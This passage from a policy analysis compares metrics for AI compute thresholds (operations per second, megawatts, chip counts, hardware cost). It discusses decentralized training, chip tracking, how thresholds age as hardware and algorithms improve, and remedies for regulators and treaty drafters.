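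*DiLoCoX* (2025) gives the example of a model with 100 billion parameters trained at three sites. One exchange moves about 533 gigabytes, which takes 71 minutes over a link of 1 gigabit per second. If the sites train for 500 steps of one second between exchanges, they compute for about 8 minutes and then wait for more than an hour. Compressing the data more than tenfold cuts the transfer to about 7 minutes, and the sites can transfer the data while they train the next 500 steps.

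By the same numbers, a single link at the order's threshold of 100 gigabits per second would need 43 seconds for each second of training if the machines exchanged data after every step. If they exchanged data every 500 steps, the link would be busy for 43 seconds in every 8 minutes, even without compression. The threshold therefore no longer reliably separates machines that can train together from machines that can't. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey of model designs, notes that decentralized training typically uses links below 10 gigabits per second, which is slower than any speed threshold in these rules.

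How widely a developer can spread a training run across sites depends partly on who owns the network between them. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers linked by its own fast connections, which exchanged corrections after every step. Scher and Thiergart cite outside estimates that Gemini training used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or roughly 50,000 to 78,000 chips. The largest developers could therefore already divide a run among sites in 2023, and a rule applied to one building at a time would have covered only part of it.

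Training runs over the public internet are far smaller. *Agora* (2026) describes one from this year that used contributors' machines to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text). This took about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is more than twice the level at which Scher and colleagues would require inspectors' approval, but one-fortieth of the level they would ban and about one twenty-thousandth of the largest runs of 2025. The system would have needed 34 days at its peak speed of 171,500 tokens per second.

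Volunteers have assembled much more hardware than that for other purposes. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first such pool to pass 10^18 FLOP/s, the rate at which Aguirre would start requiring permission. But its machines worked on separate small tasks and rarely had to communicate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites Folding@home only to indicate the scale that might be possible and does not estimate the largest possible training run.

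The extra cost of decentralized training is even less certain. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) criticizes companies that demonstrate such training for not usually reporting the total cost of computing and communication. In *Agora*, the peak speed corresponds to 4.31 tokens per trillion operations. If this figure is based on the machines' rated speed, it suggests they did useful work at about 21 percent of that speed, roughly half of what one might expect in a data center. Scher and Thiergart assume, for illustration, a 30 percent penalty for a run divided among 20 sites. They argue that a state willing to break a treaty would readily accept this penalty, and they are probably right, since a government that badly wanted the model could afford even twice the cost.

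More efficient chips make the problem worse. A developer would have needed eight 10-megawatt sites with H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, but would need only two or three with Rubins.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart's main reason for tracking chips is that small sites may be hard to find. If 20 small sites can do the work of one large one, inspectors would have to find all of them, and each might look like any other commercial building. The newest chips need liquid cooling, which might make a site easier to recognize, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could hide the difference.

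Tracking AI chips would also spare inspectors from visiting the many data centers that have none. Few companies can make these chips, and a secret chip factory would be much harder to build than a secret data center. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that a monitoring system would have to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory and that one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

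Once a chip leaves the factory, the authority has to keep track of it. It could do this with visits and cameras, or the chip could report its own location by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. But the chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think that chips would probably need better protection against tampering before this method is used.

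Tracking new chips doesn't cover the millions already in use. Owners would have to declare those when the agreement began, and inspectors would have to search for any undeclared chips, which would involve the same difficulties as finding small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this search has to succeed only once if no new chips can escape tracking afterward.

A tracking system would also cover a larger share of computing capacity over time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the chips sold in any 12 months would make up about 60 percent of all the capacity sold to date. Tracking new chips would therefore cover more than half of the total after one year and about 84 percent after two, even if inspectors found no older chips. However, each year of delay would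 more than double the untracked stock. A treaty that capped chip production would slow this growth, so older chips would matter for longer.

The case for chips is weaker within one country, where Scher and Thiergart concede that watching data centers may be enough. Companies are also more likely than states to have employees who would report a hidden site. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. All five are American, so a US regulator could learn where most of that capacity is by asking them, and could check their answers for the large sites against permits, utility bills and satellite images.

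## Which facility metric stays meaningful longest?

A threshold can stop serving its purpose in two ways. The drafters of an AI treaty want the best model that anyone can build below the threshold to remain about as harmless as when they signed. A threshold that achieves this passes the constant-capability test. Officials who write a reporting rule usually want it to identify only the few largest facilities. A threshold that still does so after several years passes the largest-sites test.

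While the largest sites keep growing, no fixed number passes both tests, whatever its unit. A site's computing capacity is its size in some unit, such as megawatts or chips, times the capacity it gets from each unit. The growth rates multiply in the same way:

yearly growth in capacity = yearly growth in units × yearly growth in capacity per unit

As the largest sites add units, they move further above a fixed threshold and smaller sites start to cross it, so the threshold does worse on the largest-sites test. It does worse on the constant-capability test as each unit gains capacity, because more computing then fits below it. The left side of the equation is the same for every unit, so a unit that does better on one test must do worse on the other.

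### How fast the largest sites grow

The table shows how many times larger the leading systems become each year. The first two columns come from Pilz and colleagues, with 90 percent confidence intervals in brackets. Their data run to March 2025, though the 8-bit data start only in July 2021.

| | All owners, 16-bit | Company-owned, 8-bit | Epoch AI, since mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 2.5 (2.4–2.7) | 3.2 (2.8–3.6) | 3.3 (2.3–5.1) |
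| Power | 2.0 (1.8–2.2) | 2.6 (2.3–2.9) | 2.3 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 (1.8–2.1) | 2.4 (2.1–2.7) | |
| Chips | 1.6 (1.5–1.8) | 2.1 (1.9–2.5) | |

Epoch AI fitted its capacity trend to only ten record-setting observations. To test how errors in those observations could affect the trend, it randomly altered the capacities and opening dates 1,000 times. Ninety percent of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1, a range Epoch AI calls illustrative. The power figure is Epoch AI's reported ten-month doubling time, converted to a yearly rate.

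Recent growth has been faster than the long-run trend. In 2025 Pilz and colleagues projected from their trend that the leading system would have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, but Meta's Prometheus site already had about 760,000 at the end of May. Company-owned systems measured at 8 bits match Epoch's newer data most closely, so the second column is probably the better guide to current growth in cost and chip counts.

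The growth also comes in jumps. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several projects would bring the size of the largest site back to its trend. An official who measured only during that gap would find almost no growth.

### Three years below a fixed threshold

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold in each unit at the size of today's largest site and never updates it. The next table applies the long-run rates for all owners, 2.5, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.6, for three years.

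| Unit of the threshold | Threshold as a share of the largest site | Capacity that fits below it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, fixed format | 1/16 | Unchanged |
| Megawatts | 1/8 | 2 times as much |
| Hardware cost | 1/7 | 2.3 times as much |
| Chips | 1/4 | 4 times as much |

Megawatts do better than operations per second on the largest-sites test and worse on the constant-capability test. The doubling in the last column comes from dividing 16 by 8. The 34 percent annual efficiency gain that Pilz and colleagues measured directly gives a factor of 2.4 instead.

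The gap is wider at Epoch's recent rates. After three years, a threshold in operations per second would cover any site with at least 1/36 of the largest site's computing capacity, and a threshold in megawatts would cover any site with at least 1/12 of its power draw. The power threshold would age more slowly because capacity per megawatt would have tripled.

### What each unit counts

**Operations in any format.** A rule that counts operations in whatever number format a chip runs fastest stops singling out the largest sites soonest, because a site's counted operations can grow faster than its useful arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year at 16 bits, and 3.0 when they took the best rate among 32, 16 and 8 bits. Their data end before 4-bit training could add to the difference. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes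 about 25,000 NVIDIA Rubin chips at 16 bits but only 2,900 at the 4-bit training rate.

**Operations at a fixed format.** H100-equivalents and Total Processing Performance (TPP) remove most of this drift, which makes them the best units for the constant-capability test. The choice of format still matters, since one Rubin is about 4 H100-equivalents at 16 bits and nearly 9 at 8 bits. A format can also fall out of use, as 64-bit arithmetic did in AI, and chip designers could then neglect it with little effect on their customers. A rule that uses a chip's highest TPP across all the formats it supports is harder to avoid this way.

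**Chip count** looks best on the largest-sites test because it grows slowest, but a threshold based on it often covers the wrong sites. China's Sunway OceanLight, the leading system in 2021, had 108,000 chips and the capacity of about 6,000 H100s. A Meta cluster of 2024 had 25,000 chips and four times that capacity. A threshold of 50,000 chips would have covered only the weaker machine. It would also give owners a reason to buy fewer, faster chips, and manufacturers a reason to put more silicon into each chip.

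A cost threshold becomes outdated at nearly the same rate as a power threshold, but it is harder to apply. Pilz and colleagues expect their estimates of hardware cost to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90 percent of cases. The law would also have to specify whether to count the cost of chips. Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware in March 2025, while a building for its 300 megawatts would cost about $3 billion at the $10 billion per gigawatt that Pilz and colleagues assume. A $5 billion threshold would therefore cover the site only if chips counted. Operators and regulators could also disagree about how to account for inflation, bulk discounts and rented equipment.

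One current US rule, the 2025 permitting order published in the Federal Register, has a cost threshold and helps data center projects whose sponsors commit at least $500 million. This threshold excludes almost no additional data center projects, because a project must also need more than 100 megawatts of new load, and a site of that size costs around $3 billion at Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load.

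A threshold in megawatts covers bitcoin mines as well as AI sites, but outsiders can estimate power better than any of the other units.

### Better algorithms weaken every fixed threshold

So far the constant-capability test has accounted only for hardware. Developers also find better model designs and training methods, so reaching a given capability takes fewer operations each year. Scher and colleagues estimate in their draft treaty that the number falls by a factor of three a year.

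The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months in models from 2012 to 2023. Their 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3. Over three years, the computation needed would fall 27-fold at a factor of three a year, 6-fold at the low end of the interval and nearly 150-fold at the high end.

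Even this range may not apply to the models a treaty would cover. The study measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill could fall at a different rate. The eleven-year average also includes rare, large advances, such as the transformer design that nearly all language models now use, and nobody can predict when the next one will come. Methods that save a lot of compute on a huge cluster may save much less on a small one. If so, the factor of three is too pessimistic for the low thresholds in some treaty drafts.

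Still, algorithms probably matter more to this test than the choice of unit does. Over three years, a fixed limit in megawatts loosens by a factor of about two relative to one in operations per second. Algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year loosens either limit by a factor of 27 over the same period. A treaty therefore needs a threshold that falls over time, or a ban on the research that makes lowering it necessary, much more than it needs the ideal unit.

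A falling threshold soon covers facilities too small for inspectors to find. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which an enforcement method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and they put it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for satellite detection. A threshold that started at the 2023 US level of 101,000 H100s and fell by a factor of three a year would reach that size in 2.1 years. It would reach 16 H100s, the threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in eight years.

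| Yearly factor | From 101,000 to 10,000 H100s | From 101,000 to 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.9 years | 15 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 8.0 years |
| 5.3 | 1.4 years | 5.2 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking newly made chips has no such breaking point, since every chip is tracked no matter how few a violation requires. The exception they give is a secret chip factory. Building one for frontier chips is infeasible today, but a violation that needs less computing could use simpler chips from a smaller factory. They expect detection of hidden data centers to fail before that happens. Either way, a government that promises to keep lowering a facility threshold will also have to build a chip-tracking system within a few years.

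### Scheduled revision

The simplest remedy is to require officials to reconsider the threshold on set dates. The main advantage is that operators know exactly which threshold applies between reviews.

The statute should specify which test the threshold must meet, not just tell the agency to keep it up to date, because the two tests call for changes in opposite directions. Each year, officials would have to raise a threshold in operations per second by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 to keep covering only the largest sites, but lower it by a factor of about three to hold capability constant. An agency left to choose between these would be making policy, and both industry and its critics could reasonably accuse it of misreading the law.

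The schedule also has to be quick. American officials took an average of 20.5 months to revise their old computer export limit. The largest sites now grow 5 to 8 times larger in that time, and algorithms improve by a factor of 6 or 7.

Frequent cuts to the threshold are hard on developers. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. If the threshold falls by a factor of three each year, it falls ninefold in two years, so a facility planned at one-eighth of the threshold when construction starts could be above it when it opens two years later. Exempting buildings already under construction would protect these developers, but it would also start a rush to begin construction before every revision.

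Each revision to a treaty requires a new negotiation. A party that has fallen behind has a reason to delay a change until it gets something in return, and the old number stays in force during the talks.

### Automatic indexing

A law can avoid repeated decisions by adjusting its threshold with a formula. The formula can change the threshold by a fixed percentage, which lets anyone calculate it for any future year, or tie it to a measured statistic.

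A threshold that rises by a fixed percentage each year depends on an accurate growth forecast. Suppose a law sets the threshold at half the capacity of the largest site and multiplies it by 3.3 each year to match Epoch's central estimate. If the true rate is 2.3, the low end of Epoch's range, after three years the threshold is 48 percent above the largest site's capacity and covers no facilities. If the true rate is 5.1, the threshold is only 14 percent of the largest site's capacity by then and covers far more facilities than the legislature intended.

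A measured statistic corrects such errors, but somebody has to produce it. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for record sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, which is accurate enough for research on secretive companies but not for deciding who has broken the law. The register itself would be a better source, and operators' reports for one year would set the threshold for the next. The regulator would have to audit the largest sites, because one false report could move the threshold for everyone.

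No comparable statistic exists for algorithmic progress. Researchers infer its yearly rate from many models over many years, and their estimates differ by a factor of three. If a treaty indexed its threshold to algorithmic progress, whoever chose the benchmark and the method would in practice set the threshold. The parties might more easily agree on a simple schedule of cuts to the threshold, with an annual meeting to correct the schedule.

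An index requires one agreement instead of many, but the parties must accept in advance a number they can't predict. If the threshold falls, they could have to give up machines they now own legally.

### Thresholds relative to the largest site

A relative threshold covers every site above a stated share of the largest site, or of the world's total, rather than above a fixed number. It therefore passes the largest-sites test almost by definition.

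Epoch's table of sites allows a comparison of the two kinds of threshold from January 2025, when both covered the same number of sites. The fixed threshold is 50,500 H100-equivalents, or 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits.

| Date | Largest site, H100-equivalents | Sites above 50,500 | Sites above half of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 100,000 | 6 | 6 |
| December 31, 2025 | 470,000 | 21 | 5 |
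| June 11, 2026 | 760,000 | 34 | 5 |

Epoch's data were less complete for early 2025, so some of the increase in the fixed column may come from better coverage. This should affect the relative column less, since Epoch looks for the biggest sites first. With the threshold at a quarter of the largest site, the count rises from 8 to 11 to 14, which suggests that mid-sized sites have been catching up with the largest.

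The same threshold does very badly on the constant-capability test. A site at the limit had 50,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025 and 380,000 seventeen months later, when algorithms were also better.

A relative threshold also cannot work as a ban. If the threshold is half the size of the largest site, the largest site always exceeds it. If a government closed every site above the threshold, the next largest would become the reference and would have to close too, until none were left. A treaty could ban sites larger than half of the record on a given date, but that would be a fixed threshold.

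For reporting, the main drawback is legal uncertainty, because an operator's duties depend on what a competitor builds. In late November 2026 the threshold, half of Colossus 2's capacity, would be about 740,000 H100-equivalents. On Epoch AI's schedule from June, a Google site called Goodnight would raise it to 1 million on October 1, 2027, and a site of 900,000 would drop out of the register even though nothing about it had changed. A data center in Cedar Rapids would raise the threshold to 1.75 million six weeks later, but that project has since slipped, which makes the threshold even harder to predict.

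Pilz and colleagues use such a cutoff in their database, which includes a system only if it has at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when it opens. The cutoff was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had risen to 2,000 by March 2025. A system that qualified at opening stays in the database even if the cutoff later rises above it. A law could copy this rule to keep sites from dropping out, but the register would slowly fill with old machines. Recalculating the threshold once a year would at least let operators know what to expect for twelve months.

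Publishing the threshold would also reveal the size of the leader's site, since anyone could double the number. Basing the threshold on the average of the ten largest sites would hide that size, and the threshold would move less when a single site opened.

Diplomats would probably find relative thresholds difficult. In June 2026, all five sites above half of the record were in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. A treaty duty that began at half of the record would bind American companies and exempt China's known sites, and each new American record would let everyone else build larger sites before the duty applied to them.

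### Share of world capacity, and rank

A threshold can also be set as a share of the world's total computing capacity, which depends less on one company's construction schedule. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data, estimates that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. The central rate is the same for the record site, so the two kinds of threshold should rise together. Epoch later made a lower estimate of 2.6-fold growth in a year. If that rate holds while the record keeps growing at its earlier pace, a threshold based on the total will gradually fall behind the largest sites.

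Epoch AI uses the capacity sold through 2025, 20.2 million H100-equivalents, as the total at the end of March 2026. Ten known sites exceeded 1 percent of that, or 202,000 H100-equivalents. Because the total is estimated from chip makers' revenue, an operator just above 1 percent could fairly dispute the total.

A rule for the ten largest sites always covers ten sites, even if fifty could train a dangerous model or none could. An operator also can't work out its own rank without knowing the sizes of its rivals' sites, so the regulator would have to collect reports from many more than ten operators and then tell the top ten about their extra duties.

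### The "frontier AI data center" of January 2025

The United States briefly had a relative definition of an AI facility. On January 14, 2025, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It defined a "frontier AI data center" as one that could be used to develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art at the time, in either performance or the computational resources used to develop it.

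The definition contained no figures for operations, chips or megawatts, so it could not go out of date, but it was also very vague. The largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit throughput, a site needs about 490,000 H100-equivalents to finish such a run in 30 days, but only about 40,000 to finish it in a year. Of the 39 working sites in Epoch's table for June 2026, 4 meet the definition if the limit is 30 days, and 37 meet it if the limit is a year.

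The looser reading is plausible. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the computing performance that the largest training runs required. A site with much lower computing performance than the largest could therefore have trained a state-of-the-art model. The alternative based on model performance widens the definition further, because a developer with better methods could match the best models on a smaller site.

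The vagueness did little harm in that order. The order directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for such data centers, with operation planned by the end of 2027. Companies wanted to qualify, and officials could use their judgment in choosing among them. If the same words had triggered a duty to report, operators would have had to guess the size of their competitors' secret training runs to know whether they were breaking the law.

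President Trump's permitting order of July 23, 2025, revoked Executive Order 14141 and replaced its definition with a fixed threshold of 100 megawatts, according to the order's text in the Federal Register. The new threshold is easy to apply but will mean something different every year, a problem the 14141 definition avoided by using terms that nobody could apply precisely.

### A low power threshold with a chip count

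The last remedy uses both power and chip counts. Operators above a low power threshold must register, and inspectors use the chip counts on their forms to choose which sites to visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar sequence. Inspectors would locate AI hardware, exclude sites that cannot support a large training run, and check what the remaining sites are doing. They could exclude sites with few AI chips based on operators' declarations, confirmed by visits.

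In this arrangement, the power threshold only has to stay low enough that no site below it can exceed the inspection threshold, so it doesn't have to track the frontier. How long it stays low enough depends on the gap between the two thresholds. The table starts from the efficiency of Colossus in March 2025, applies a gain of 34 percent a year, and sets the inspection threshold at 101,000 H100-equivalents.

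| Registration threshold | Capacity of a site just below it, March 2025 | Lasts, if the inspection threshold is fixed | Lasts, if it falls by a factor of 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 67,000 H100-equivalents | 1.4 years | 4 months |
| 25 MW | 17,000 | 6 years | 1.3 years |
| 5 MW | 3,400 | 12 years | 2.4 years |
| 500 kW | 340 | 20 years | 4 years |

A registration threshold of 100 megawatts would already have failed by August 2026. The 25 megawatts in Senator Warner's disclosure bill would last until about 2031, and 5 megawatts until the late 2030s, as long as nobody lowers the inspection threshold. If chips instead improve by 60 percent a year, 5 megawatts would last 7 years rather than 12. The last column is much worse, because a treaty that lowers its inspection threshold to keep up with algorithms would have to lower its registration threshold even faster, and would soon be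 registering small offices.

For domestic rules, this combination gives the most legal certainty of the four remedies. An operator can find its power in the building's electrical design and its chips in its invoices, and neither figure depends on a competitor. The combination is also fairly easy to negotiate, because several governments already keep energy registers and would only have to add fields to a form. However, thousands of sites with no AI chips would have to file paperwork, and a government would have to protect a confidential list of chip locations from spies and thieves.

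Like every other facility metric, it becomes less useful if developers spread training over several sites. Pilz and colleagues expect them to do so, because the leading system is projected to need 9 gigawatts in 2030 and they doubt that companies can secure so much power in one place. They suggest that a company's total capacity may then matter more than its largest machine. The largest site would then grow more slowly, so fixed thresholds would look durable on the largest-sites test, even though they would be measuring single sites when company totals mattered more. A register with chip counts and owners' names would let officials add up a company's capacity across sites, which a list of sites above a high threshold would not.

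### Which metric suits which purpose

A rule about AI services also needs a unit for memory bandwidth, which is measured in bytes per second. Pilz and colleagues note that NVIDIA's memory-rich H20 runs some trained models about as well as the H100 does. They recommend measuring training by operations per second and inference by memory bandwidth.

| Purpose | Test that matters | Metric | Revision | Main cost |
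|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the largest AI sites | Largest sites | H100-equivalents, as a share of the record or of the ten largest sites' average | Once a year, from the previous year's reports | Duties depend on competitors' construction |
| Limit what anyone can train without oversight | Constant capability | TPP or H100-equivalents, with a memory limit | Scheduled cuts, with an annual correction | Owners lose the use of legal machines, and small sites are hard to find |
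| Limit the number of AI agents | Constant capability | Memory bandwidth, together with TPP | Cuts as software for running models improves | Bandwidth and arithmetic have no fixed exchange rate |
| Find sites to inspect | Constant capability, for the gap between the two thresholds | 5 MW or less to register, then a chip count | Every few years, sooner if the inspection threshold falls | Many forms from sites without AI chips |
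| Choose sites for permits or subsidies | Largest sites | Megawatts of new load | Every few years | Computing capacity per megawatt keeps rising |
| Plan the electricity grid | Neither | Megawatts | Only when the grid's needs change | Little information about AI |
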